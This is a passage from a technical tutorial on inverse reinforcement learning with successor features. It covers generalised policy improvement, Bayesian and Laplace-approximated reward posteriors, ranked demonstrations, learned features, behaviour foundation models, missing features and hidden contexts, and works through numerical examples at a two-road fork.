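Barreto and colleagues wanted an agent to benefit from earlier tasks when its reward changed. Their agent stores the successor features of several policies, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on. Given new weights, it scores each action by the best stored policy that could follow it:

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of max ψᵢ(s,a)·w

where the maximum is over the stored policies i. They call this generalised policy improvement (GPI) and prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. It can do better than all of them, because it may rely on different policies in different states. If the estimated Q-values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

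Suppose we add a gate g before the fork, where the agent can enter and go to s₀, or leave for an absorbing state with no reward. Entering has successor features (8.1, 0) under a policy that takes a₁ at the fork and (0, 8.1) under one that takes a₂. Leaving has (0, 0). With weights (−1, 1), an agent that has stored only the a₁ policy scores entering at −8.1, so it leaves and gets no reward. An agent that has stored both policies scores entering at 8.1, so it enters and takes a₂.

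GPI is therefore not always optimal. Barreto and colleagues bound the loss if each stored policy was optimal for some earlier weights wᵢ:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φmax × min‖w − wᵢ‖ + ε)

The bound depends on the distance from w to the nearest earlier task and on φmax, the greatest length of any feature vector. With γ = 0.9, φmax = 1 and exact Q-values, the loss is at most 2 if an earlier task is at a distance of 0.1 from w.

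Successor features were tested in a four-room maze, where an agent collected some objects and avoided others while the rewards changed from task to task. Over 250 tasks, the agent earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies without successor features. That method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, show how to choose the stored policies so that GPI gives an optimal policy. They build a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every possible w. At the gate, three policies are enough: enter and take a₁, enter and take a₂, or leave. The paper considers only non-negative weights that add up to 1, for which leaving is never the only optimal choice. An IRL learner usually has to consider negative weights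 too, so it may need a larger set.

### Inference as logistic regression

Replacing the Q-values in the Boltzmann likelihood with dot products gives

P(a|s,w) = exp(βψ(s,a)·w) / Σ exp(βψ(s,a′)·w)

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses this likelihood, with a ψ that also depends on a context the learner may not see. In the paper, the likelihood has a temperature α = 1/β.

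Suppose for now that ψ is fixed. With two actions, the probability of a₁ becomes

P(a₁|s,w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βw·[ψ(s,a₁) − ψ(s,a₂)]))

This is the formula for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs are the differences in successor features, the outcome is the expert's choice, and the coefficients are the unknown reward weights. With more than two actions, the same argument gives multinomial logistic regression.

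Each observed choice adds βψ(s,a)·w − ln Σ exp(βψ(s,a′)·w) to the log-likelihood. The first term is linear in w and the logarithm of the sum is convex, so their difference is concave. The logarithm of a Gaussian prior is also concave, so the log posterior is concave. It therefore has no separate peaks, and a program can reach the maximum by following the gradient uphill.

For a Gaussian prior with mean w₀ and variance σ₀² for each weight, the gradient is

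β Σ [ψ(s,a) − ψ̄(s)] − (w − w₀)/σ₀²

The sum runs over the demonstrations, and ψ̄(s) is the average of ψ(s,a′) over the actions a′, using the model's current probabilities. If the expert's choices lead to more of some feature than the model predicts, the weight on that feature rises. The last term pulls the weights back towards the prior.

At the fork with β = 0.2 and both weights at zero, the model gives each action a probability of one half, so ψ̄(s₀) is (4.5, 4.5). Action a₁ has successor features (9, 0), so a choice of a₁ contributes 0.2 × (4.5, −4.5) = (0.9, −0.9) to the gradient. This contribution shrinks as the model gives a₁ a higher probability.

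### The Laplace approximation

Logistic regression has no exact formula for the posterior. Vuorio and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the maximum. Let w* be the most probable weights. The gradient is zero there, so near w* the log posterior is approximately

ln P(w|D) ≈ ln P(w*|D) − ½(w − w*)ᵀA(w − w*)

The matrix A contains the second derivatives of the log posterior at w*, with their signs reversed. In other words, it is the negative of the Hessian. Taking the exponential gives a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance A⁻¹. For this model,

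A = I/σ₀² + β² Σ C(s)

where the sum runs over the demonstrated choices and C(s) is the covariance matrix of ψ(s,a′) when the model picks the action a′. A choice is therefore most informative when the actions lead to very different features and the model cannot predict which one the expert will take.

The covariance should be the inverse of the negative Hessian, but Vuorio and colleagues' theorem gives it as the Hessian itself. In the example below, their formula would give each weight a variance of −1.94, which is impossible. The error doesn't affect the policies in their paper, since these depend only on the mean reward.

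Suppose the expert picks a₁ three times at the fork, β is 0.2, and each weight has a standard normal prior. The likelihood depends only on the difference w₁ − w₂, which has a prior standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Setting the gradient to zero gives

w₁ − w₂ = 10.8 × (1 − P(a₁)),

which holds when the difference is about 1.17 and P(a₁) is 0.89. The negative second derivative with respect to the difference is 0.5 from the prior plus 3 × 1.8² × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.94, from the choices. The variance is therefore 1/1.44, and the standard deviation is 0.83. Numerical integration gives the exact posterior for comparison.

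| | Prior | Laplace approximation | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of w₁ − w₂ | 0 | 1.17 | 1.44 |
| Standard deviation of w₁ − w₂ | 1.41 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Probability that a₂ is the better action | 50% | 8% | 3% |
| Standard deviation of w₁ + w₂ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The exact posterior is skewed because three choices of a₁ are strong evidence against a large preference for s₂ but barely distinguish a strong preference for s₁ from a very strong one. A Gaussian approximation is symmetric, so it puts too much probability on s₂ being better. It still shows that the demonstrations provide no information about the sum of the weights, which keeps its prior distribution.

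The most probable weights are (0.59, −0.59). As with Ng and Russell's rules of thumb, s₂ gets a negative reward that the demonstrations don't support, but here the posterior also shows how weak the estimate is. Each weight has a standard deviation of 0.82, so a positive w₂ remains plausible.

Vuorio and colleagues justify the approximation with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that under certain conditions a posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate. One condition is that the data identify the parameters, but demonstrations at the fork never identify the sum of the weights. The posterior for the sum stays Gaussian only because the prior was.

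They also examine how the inferred preference changes with the assumed reliability of the expert, which the likelihood cannot separate from the size of the rewards. At β = 2, the most probable difference at the fork falls from 1.17 to 0.32. They argue that the difference keeps growing as the expert becomes noisier, but this is because they set the strength of the prior through σ₀²/α and hold that ratio fixed, which widens the prior as the temperature rises. If the prior itself stays fixed, the difference is only 0.51 at β = 0.02, since nearly random choices provide little evidence.

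### The optimal successor features depend on the weights

Fixing ψ was harmless at the fork because the agent has nothing left to decide after s₀. In most problems it does, and the expert's later decisions depend on the reward. The Boltzmann likelihood uses

Q*(s,a) = max ψ^π(s,a)·w

where the maximum is over all policies π. Each policy contributes a linear function of w, and Q* follows whichever is highest. In a finite problem this makes Q* piecewise linear in w, and Choi and Kim prove that it is convex. Within a region of weights that share an optimal policy, one ψ gives the right Q-values and the logistic regression is exact. At the border of the region, the program needs a different ψ.

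The log posterior may then no longer be concave, because the term for the expert's chosen action, βQ*(s,a), is convex in w rather than linear. Adding a convex function to a concave one can create several peaks.

For example, suppose the expert enters the gate in three episodes and each recording stops before the choice at the fork. Entering is worth 8.1 times the larger of w₁ and w₂, and leaving is worth zero. With β = 0.2 and standard normal priors, the posterior has one peak at (0.91, 0) and another at (0, 0.91). The density at each peak is about a third higher than at any point where the two weights are equal. The demonstrations show that the expert wants something beyond the gate, but not which road leads to it.

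An algorithm that assumes the expert will take a₁ at the fork uses the successor features (8.1, 0) for entering. Its logistic regression has a single peak at (0.91, 0). Taking a₁ is optimal there, which matches the assumption, so the algorithm stops. A Laplace approximation around this point would miss most of the posterior's other peak, which accounts for half of the total probability.

Practical algorithms alternate between the two unknowns, improving the estimate of ψ for the policy that is optimal under w while w is fixed, then taking a gradient step on w while ψ is fixed. Vuorio and colleagues first train ψ only on the expert's recorded steps, taking the next action from the record, which doesn't require w. They then add simulated steps, for which the next action is the one with the highest ψ·w. The simulated steps matter because computing the likelihood also requires ψ for actions the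 expert didn't take.

When we learn ψ from the record, we assume that the expert acts optimally later in the episode. If an expert takes a₁ at the fork only 80 per cent of the time, the successor features learned for entering are (6.48, 1.62) instead of (8.1, 0).

Vuorio and colleagues aim only for a stable local optimum. They state that the weights should have a lower learning rate than ψ so that ψ can keep up, but for two of their experiments they list a rate for the weights that is ten times higher than the rate for ψ.

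Another option is to prepare ψ for many possible rewards in advance. With a convex coverage set, the program can find Q* for any candidate by taking the largest of several dot products. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) uses successor features that take the weights as an input, so Q(s,a,w) = ψ(s,a,w)·w. A single network can then represent a family of policies, but its estimates are approximate.

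Small errors in Q-values can have a large effect on Bayesian inference. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that transfer methods that avoid further reinforcement learning offer only loose guarantees, so accurate likelihood ratios are hard to compute. At β = 0.2, if GPI underestimates one action's Q-value by 2, the odds of a single choice change by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5. Over ten such choices, the error could reach a factor of about 55.

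### Rewards that the features cannot express

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two main limits of successor features. They provide no direct route to the optimal policy, and somebody has to define the features and may leave out something important.

Assuming a linear reward can restrict an IRL learner, because it cannot use the unknown reward as a feature. Barreto and colleagues say that a linear reward "is not restrictive" because one of the features could be the reward itself, which is true for an agent that observes its reward. An IRL learner could instead use a separate feature for every state and action, which can represent any reward r(s,a). It would then need one weight per state–action pair, and evidence about one pair would not inform its estimates for the others unless the prior linked them.

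*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) describes how an agent that can observe rewards at some states can use least squares to find the closest linear approximation to the reward, w·φ. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees for GPI to rewards that the features cannot represent exactly. The approximation errors add up over time, so if w·φ is within 0.1 of the true reward at every step and γ is 0.9, a policy's Q-values can be wrong by as much as 1.

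An IRL learner observes no rewards, so it finds the weights that best explain the expert's choices, even if the real reason for those choices is not among the features. Suppose the expert prefers s₁ for its view, and the learner's only feature is quietness, which is 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂. The learner will infer that the expert values quiet, and further demonstrations will make it more certain. Given a choice between a quiet road with no view and a noisy road with a good view, it will pick the quiet road with high confidence, although the expert would prefer the other. The posterior measures uncertainty about the weights given the features, and does not account for the possibility that a feature is missing.

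A feature with the same value in both states is less harmful because it leaves the learner uncertain. Both actions then have the same successor features, so the model gives each a probability of one half whatever the weight is, and the posterior stays equal to the prior.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Brown and Niekum avoid Q* by changing the kind of evidence. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REX), learns from pairs of trajectories in which someone has marked one as better. If fᵢ and fⱼ are the sums of the features along trajectories i and j, the probability that j ranks higher is

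exp(βw·fⱼ) / (exp(βw·fᵢ) + exp(βw·fⱼ))

This is again a logistic regression on w, with fⱼ − fᵢ as the input. The sums fᵢ and fⱼ come from recorded trajectories, so they do not depend on w, as the successor features of an optimal policy do. The program calculates them once and can test a candidate reward without planning.

Brown and Niekum applied B-REX to five Atari games. They trained a neural network on the rankings, froze all but its last layer, and used that layer's 65 inputs as features. An MCMC sampler then generated 100,000 weight vectors in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of training to produce a single sample. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) report the same times in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They add that the laptop did not use its graphics processor, whereas the ten-hour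 figure is for a powerful graphics processor.

Most of this saving comes from replacing the Boltzmann likelihood with rankings, so it does not show how much successor features would speed up inference from unranked demonstrations. Storing the feature sums also saves time, since the program would otherwise have to run the network on every frame of every trajectory for each candidate. The five minutes do not include training the network.

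The rankings contain information that ordinary demonstrations lack. Brown and Niekum ranked all 66 pairs of 12 imperfect demonstrations by their true game scores, which the learner did not see. They then trained agents on the posterior mean reward and on the MAP reward, and compared the results with those of T-REX, an earlier method that learns a single reward from the same rankings.

| Average score | Best demonstration | B-REX, mean reward | B-REX, MAP reward | T-REX |
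|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 879 | 1,843 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 393 | 420 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 450 | 570 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 967 | 571 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,033 |

Both versions of B-REX beat the best demonstration in four of the five games. The MAP reward led to a higher score than the mean reward in every game except Seaquest, though the difference in Space Invaders was negligible.

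Brown and Niekum use successor features in the strict sense to evaluate a finished policy. They estimate its expected feature totals from 30 runs, and one matrix multiplication then gives its return under all 100,000 sampled rewards. In Breakout, they tested a policy that never releases the ball and so scores nothing, but keeps the game running for almost 100,000 steps. Its average return over the posterior was 6,256, compared with 88 for the agent trained on the mean reward, apparently because many sampled rewards gave a small reward for every step. The fifth percentile of its returns was −135, compared with 25 for the trained agent, so the problem with this useless policy was visible in the spread of the posterior even though the average reward ranked it highest. In some of the other games, the posterior was less useful for ranking policies, possibly because the network's features overfitted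 the 12 demonstrations.

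## Can the features be learned from the demonstrations?

With successor features, testing a candidate reward takes little compute, but someone must first choose the features φ. Choosing them is easy at the fork but hard for a video game that the learner sees as raw pixels. PsiPhi-learning extracts features from the demonstrations of several experts. BASIS learns them in advance from practice tasks with known rewards. Successor feature matching learns them while it copies the expert. All three methods return point estimates rather than posteriors, so they don't measure how uncertain the reward is.

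### Features that several experts share

Drivers on the same road have different destinations but respond to the same things, such as lanes and other cars. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) uses this to separate what demonstrators have in common from what each one wants. Each demonstrator k has its own successor features ψₖ and weights wₖ, but all share φ. The learner knows who produced each trajectory but sees no rewards. The method assumes that demonstrator k picks actions with probability proportional to exp(ψₖ(s,a)·wₖ), so the length of wₖ absorbs β.

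The first loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

L₁ = −Σ ln [exp(ψₖ(s,a)·wₖ) / Σ exp(ψₖ(s,a′)·wₖ)]

The outer sum runs over the recorded steps and the inner sum over the available actions a′. This loss trains ψₖ and wₖ to predict behaviour and does not involve φ. The second loss brings in the features:

L₂ = Σ ‖ψₖ(s,a) − φ(s,a) − γψₖ(s′,a′)‖

Here (s′,a′) is the next recorded state and action. Ordinary temporal-difference learning holds φ fixed and adjusts ψ until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. The inverse version also adjusts φ to match the features implied by the fitted ψₖ. The program alternates between minimizing the two losses, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and then computes each demonstrator's reward as φ·wₖ.

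With a single demonstrator and a weight of 1, ψ is the Q-function and φ is the reward. The method then finds Q-values that explain the behaviour and subtracts γQ(s′,a′) from Q(s,a) to get the reward, as AVRIL does, but it gives no distribution over that reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, also recover Q-values first and the reward second, for continuous actions. In most of their tests, this cut training time to between a third and a half of the fastest competitor's.

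### Correct up to shaping

Filos and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators follow the softmax rule and both losses reach their minimum, φ·wₖ equals the demonstrator's true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus a potential shaping term. An optimal policy for φ·wₖ in the original environment is therefore also optimal for the true reward there.

The shaping term matters more here than with features chosen by hand. Suppose an expert at the fork has weights (1, 0) and β = 0.2, and so picks a₁ with probability 0.858. The first loss fixes the difference between the two fitted Q-values at 1.8, say 1.8 for a₁ and 0 for a₂. After the fork the expert has no more choices, so the behaviour does not determine the value of s₁. If the network gives s₁ a value of 2, the second loss implies a reward of 0.2 for each step in s₁ and nothing for taking a₁, which is the true reward multiplied by β.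 If the network gives s₁ a value of 0, the loss implies a reward of 1.8 for taking a₁ and nothing afterwards.

Both solutions fit the demonstrations perfectly, but the second attaches the reward to the action, which fails if the two roads swap destinations. The fork's original features ruled out this solution. A network that learns φ(s,a) can still produce it, unless the designer builds the same restriction into the network.

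### Using the features on a new task

PsiPhi-learning also lets the learner pursue a goal of its own. The learner acts, observes its own rewards, and fits φ·w′ to them, which trains the shared features further. It then chooses actions by generalised policy improvement over its own successor features and those of the demonstrators. Filos and colleagues extend Barreto and colleagues' bound on the loss of such a policy π to allow for errors in the learned rewards:

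Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [φmax min‖w′ − wₖ‖ + 2δᵣ + ‖w′‖δ_ψ + δᵣ/(1 − γ)]

The minimum is now over the demonstrators, and δᵣ and δ_ψ are the largest errors in the rewards and the successor features. Even a small reward error allows a large loss. If γ = 0.9, the successor features are perfect, and a demonstrator's weights match the learner's exactly, an error of 0.01 per step allows a loss of 2.4. The learner cannot measure δᵣ for demonstrators whose rewards it does not observe. A demonstrator with the same goal but a different β also counts as distant, because β changes the length of wₖ.

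The researchers tested the inferred rewards themselves by training a new agent on each one and measuring its return under the true reward. A score of 1.0 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. Roundabout is a traffic simulation, CoinGrid is a small grid with coloured coins, and FruitBot is a game in which the agent receives pixels as input. The comparison methods were behavioural cloning, SQIL, which rewards an agent for matching the demonstrations, and GAIL, which trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's.

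| Mean normalised return, three runs | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temporal-difference learning | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| SQIL | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |
| GAIL | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |

The ranges are standard errors. Only the Roundabout result is a clear win. The lead over GAIL in CoinGrid is about as large as the standard errors, and in FruitBot every method falls far short of an agent that knows the reward.

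The learned features made sense in CoinGrid, where the first three responded to red, green and yellow coins respectively. The designer still has to choose how many features to learn, and performance dropped when there were too few to express how the demonstrators differed. The experiments used 4 features in CoinGrid and 64 in FruitBot.

A second test in Roundabout measured how well the learner predicted other drivers' actions in held-out demonstrations. With features learned from demonstrations alone, its accuracy was a little over 80 per cent, about the same as behavioural cloning. Accuracy rose to about 95 per cent when the learner also trained the features on rewards from a series of its own tasks. Much of the features' usefulness seems to have come from those rewards.

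### Practising on known rewards first

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) introduces BASIS, a method that learns from rewarded experience before it uses demonstrations. It starts with ordinary reinforcement learning on practice tasks that have the same dynamics but different, known rewards. One loss trains φ and a weight vector wₖ for each task so that φ·wₖ predicts the observed reward. The other losses train ψ so that ψ·wₖ gives the right Q-values and ψ stays consistent with φ.

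When an expert demonstrates a new goal, BASIS keeps φ fixed and starts w at the average of the practice weights. It then adjusts w and ψ with the same two kinds of loss as PsiPhi-learning. Keeping φ fixed rules out many of the shaped rewards that could otherwise be learned. For example, if the practice tasks at the fork gave reward for each step in s₁ or s₂, the features describe those states, and no weights can express a reward for taking a₁ itself.

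Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in a fruit-picking grid and two driving simulations, with ten runs of each. In the grid, each practice task involved one kind of fruit, while the expert wanted 80 per cent red fruit, 20 per cent orange and no green. The comparison methods included IQ-Learn and a version of BASIS that practised on demonstrations instead of rewards. BASIS inferred rewards accurately from fewer than 100 trajectories, and was up to ten times more accurate than the version that practised on demonstrations. In the grid, its error after 100 demonstrations was lower than any other method's after 1,000. In the highway simulation, it kept to the expert's preferred lane 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for IQ-Learn.

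Acting well took more data than estimating the reward. In the grid, BASIS outperformed the other methods with less than a third as many demonstrations, but even with 10,000 its return was still 15 units below the expert's 40. One likely reason is that the policy depends on ψ, which has to change for each new goal, whereas φ can stay the same.

The practice tasks helped most on the roundabout, the harder driving simulation, where a version of BASIS without them did poorly. That version still matched or beat all three outside methods in the grid and on the highway. Instead of choosing features by hand, the designer has to invent practice tasks that cover what the expert might want. If no task rewards s₂, φ need not distinguish s₂ from s₀.

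### Matching features without finding a reward

A learner that only needs to act as well as the expert can skip the weights. Let ψ̂_E and ψ̂ be the expected discounted feature totals of the expert and the learner, averaged over starting states. If the true reward is w·φ and w has length at most B, then

expert's return − learner's return = w·(ψ̂_E − ψ̂) ≤ B‖ψ̂_E − ψ̂‖

The inequality holds because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. A learner that matches the expert's feature totals therefore matches the expert's return for every reward in the span of the features, without knowing which one is true. At the fork, an expert who always takes a₁ has totals of (9, 0), and a learner who takes it 80 per cent of the time has (7.2, 1.8). The difference between these totals has length 2.55, so the learner loses at most 2.55 for any weights of length 1, and it loses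 1.8 under the weights (1, 0).

Earlier methods usually closed this gap with two competing programs. One searched for the reward that best separated learner from expert, and the other trained the learner to do well on it. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, point out that the search is unnecessary. The bound becomes an equality when w points along ψ̂_E − ψ̂, so this reward can be calculated directly. In the example it is (0.71, −0.71). Their algorithm calculates this vector, changes the policy slightly to earn more under it, and repeats. The Q-values for each policy change come from the learner's successor features.

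The algorithm learns the features φ at the same time, using a separate objective. Jain and colleagues tried six objectives, and the best one trained the features so that a network could predict the next state from them and the action. If the features describe only states, the demonstrations don't need to include the expert's actions, so a video could be enough.

They gave each method one demonstration on each of ten simulated control tasks and averaged the results over ten runs. Successor feature matching beat its competitors by 16 per cent in mean normalised return, although two of them, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, had access to the expert's actions and it did not. Using a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm reduced its performance only slightly, but made the adversarial methods considerably worse.

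The guarantee covers only rewards that the learned features can express, and Jain and colleagues note that without privileged information, nobody can ensure that the true reward is among them. The method also does not identify what the expert wants. The vector (0.71, −0.71) describes where the learner currently falls short, and it vanishes once the learner succeeds. An expert who takes a₁ only 80 per cent of the time has totals of (7.2, 1.8), and a learner that matches them copies the expert's mistakes. A Bayesian learner could instead infer that s₁ is better and always go there.

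### Pretrained behaviour models

Behaviour foundation models do nearly all their computation before any demonstration arrives. They train on unlabelled recordings of an agent exploring, and learn good policies for a whole family of rewards. The forward–backward version approximates the successor representation M(s,a,s′) by the dot product F(s,a,z)·B(s′), scaled by how common s′ is in the recordings. The vector z for a reward function r is the average of r(s)B(s) over the recorded states, and the Q-values for r are approximately F(s,a,z)·z. F is a vector of successor features, and z is its weight vector.

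*Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) infers z from demonstrations in several ways. One searches for the z whose policy makes the expert's actions most probable. Another treats every state the expert visited as rewarding, which sets z to the average of B over those states. A third matches the expert's features. From a single demonstration, the first two reached 68 and 69 per cent of the expert's return on average, and feature matching reached 51 per cent. Conventional offline methods reached at most 70 per cent. The search took a minute and the averaging took less than five seconds, while the conventional methods that the researchers timed took three to 13 hours.

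Later work makes the choice of z more robust but still returns one vector. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) look for a z that imitates the expert well even if an adversary perturbs the environment. Their method needs no data from altered environments, and in simulation it did much better than the standard method when the dynamics changed. Small perturbations can add up. If the probabilities of each transition change by at most ε, the distribution of visited states can change by up to γε/(1 − γ), which is 0.45 for ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. However, the method assumes that the expert would choose the same actions after the dynamics changed. If the two roads at a fork swapped destinations, it would still try to imitate a₁. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) also works from one demonstration, but infers a goal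 to reach instead of a general reward.

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* comes closest to a posterior, with a Gaussian distribution over z. Its covariance is the inverse of λI + Σφφᵀ, where the sum runs over the states observed so far and λ sets the strength of the prior. The distribution therefore narrows in every direction that the observed features cover. The agent identified new tasks within a handful of episodes, but it learned from reward labels, which demonstrations lack. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) also starts from observed rewards, and corrects z for the part of the reward that the features don't capture.

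How much the features miss depends on the model. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the forward–backward approach can in theory represent any reward, unlike methods with preset features. In practice, B has a limited number of dimensions, and *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) calls the resulting loss of spatial precision "reward blurring". If B is nearly the same for two neighbouring states, no z can give one a much higher reward than the other, so even if an expert always stops at exactly one of them, the inferred reward will be high at both.

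### What a missing feature does to the posterior

Rawat and Rust consider it inevitable that features miss some of what the expert cares about. Such an omission can leave the posterior concentrated far from the truth. In the earlier example, the expert likes the view from s₁ and the learner's only feature is quietness. Suppose the expert picks a₁ in 858 of 1,000 episodes, β is 0.2 and the prior is standard normal. The posterior for the weight on quiet then has a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the expert's true weight of zero is 20 standard deviations from the mean.

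If the learner has both features, the same data determine only the sum of the two weights. Each weight then has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The learner is now much less certain about the weight on quiet, as it should be, because quiet and the view always varied together in the demonstrations.

A learner may detect that a feature is missing if none of the available ones explains the behaviour. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot infers β along with the weights. If the demonstrations look nearly random under every reward the robot can express, its estimate of β falls below a threshold, and it asks to be taught a new feature.

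This check fails when a known feature varies with the missing one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes people guiding a robot arm away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from a person. From one starting position, the robot's features couldn't explain the motion, so the gap could be detected. From another, moving the arm away from the person also moved it away from the laptop, so the robot inferred that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The quiet road example has the same problem, because quietness predicts the expert's choices well.

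*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks instead at how much each feature varies across demonstrations. People keep a feature steady if they are controlling it, so wide variation suggests that the demonstrations don't show what people want. The robot can then ask about that feature, but only if it is already on the list of features.

### A posterior over features as well as weights

Bayes' rule itself extends easily to unknown features:

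P(φ,w|D) ∝ P(D|φ,w) P(φ) P(w)

Doubling a feature and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged, as does any invertible linear transformation of the features with a matching change to the weights. The spread of φ or w alone is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty about the reward, which should be measured from the distribution of φ·w. B-REX samples only w and keeps its feature network frozen, so every sampled reward lacks the features that the network failed to learn.

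Some methods infer features in a limited sense. *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an earlier approach that builds composite features from logical combinations of basic ones, such as "near the exit and carrying the key". Its prior, the Indian buffet process, does not fix the number of features in advance, so the program infers that number along with the features themselves and their weights. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) argues that this is feature selection rather than feature learning, because somebody still supplies the basic features.

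A learner can also put the distribution on the reward function itself. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes how a Gaussian process does this, with a kernel that specifies how strongly the rewards of any two inputs are related. Alternatively, the learner could keep its features and add an unexplained reward for each state. At the fork, if the extra rewards for s₁ and s₂ have standard normal priors, the 1,000 episodes give the weight on quiet a posterior mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.82, instead of 1.00 and 0.05. The learner then generalises less, because part of what it learns about s₁ applies only to s₁.

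Computation is the harder problem, because each new φ needs new successor features. The successor representation M can avoid this because it does not depend on φ. Once M is stored for a policy, ψ(s,a) can be calculated for any state features as the sum of M(s,a,s′)φ(s′) over s′. A forward–backward model stores an approximate M for a whole family of policies. With such a model, a sampler could propose any reward function, average r(s)B(s) to get z, and put F(s,a,z)·z into the Boltzmann likelihood without planning. Pirotta and colleagues already maximise a similar likelihood over z, so only a prior and a sampler are missing. The model's blurring would also affect the samples, and two rewards with the same z would get the same likelihood even if a real expert would behave differently under them.

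All these approaches build φ from the recorded state. If the learner's sensors never record the view from s₁, no prior over φ(s,a) can include it.

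## What if the expert can see something the learner cannot?

An expert's choices may depend on information missing from the demonstrations. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors give them treatment A and everyone else treatment B. The dataset records the treatments but not blood pressure. Standard IRL would infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time, although every decision was correct.

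A contextual decision process adds the missing variable to the model. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a hidden context, written here as θ (theta), which stays fixed during an episode and affects both the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a,θ) and the reward r(s,a,θ). A distribution p(θ) gives the frequency of each context. Their example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location and device. (*Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) uses a similar name for a different model, in which the context is whatever the agent observes at each step.)

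Some contexts change only the dynamics. Vuorio and colleagues mention a driver who wants to turn safely at a junction in summer and winter, though the car handles differently in each season. Other contexts change the reward, as when two drivers on the same road have different destinations. If only the dynamics vary, the learner can combine evidence from all the experts to infer one shared set of weights. If the rewards vary, it has to work out which experts have the same reward.

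### Successor features for each context

Let θ = 0 be the original fork and θ = 1 a version in which the two roads have swapped ends. The expert can see which version it is in. The successor features now take the context θ as an input, so ψ(s,a,θ) is computed under the dynamics of θ and the expert's policy for that context. At the fork, ψ(s₀,a₁,0) is (9,0) and ψ(s₀,a₁,1) is (0,9). The likelihood P(a|s,θ,w) is the same softmax as before, with βψ(s,a,θ)·w in the exponent. The weights w do not depend on θ, because all the experts share one reward.

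Suppose both versions of the fork are equally common, the expert's weights are (1, 0) and β is 0.2. The expert heads for s₁ with probability 0.858 in either version, so it picks a₁ half the time overall. A learner that averages the two versions gives both actions the successor features (4.5, 4.5). Its model gives a₁ probability 0.5 whatever the weights are, so the posterior stays equal to the prior no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees. If the learner knows θ, each choice is as informative as it was at the original fork.

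A cloned policy would also pick a₁ half the time, but at random, so it would reach s₁ in only half of the episodes. The imitation gap is the loss from copying an expert who acted on information the learner lacks. Inferring the reward is only the first step in closing this gap, because a learner that knows the expert wants s₁ still has to find out which action leads there.

Vuorio and colleagues assume the learner has the features φ, a prior on the weights, a prior on the context θ, and a simulator. The simulator draws a new context for each episode and lets the program act in it, without revealing the context or any rewards. They also assume each expert acts nearly optimally in its own context. The learner has to infer the weights, the successor features, and the context θᵢ behind each demonstration τᵢ.

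### Inferring the context of each demonstration

By Bayes' rule, the posterior for the context of one demonstration is

p(θᵢ|τᵢ,w) ∝ p(θᵢ) Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ,θᵢ) P(aₜ|sₜ,θᵢ,w)

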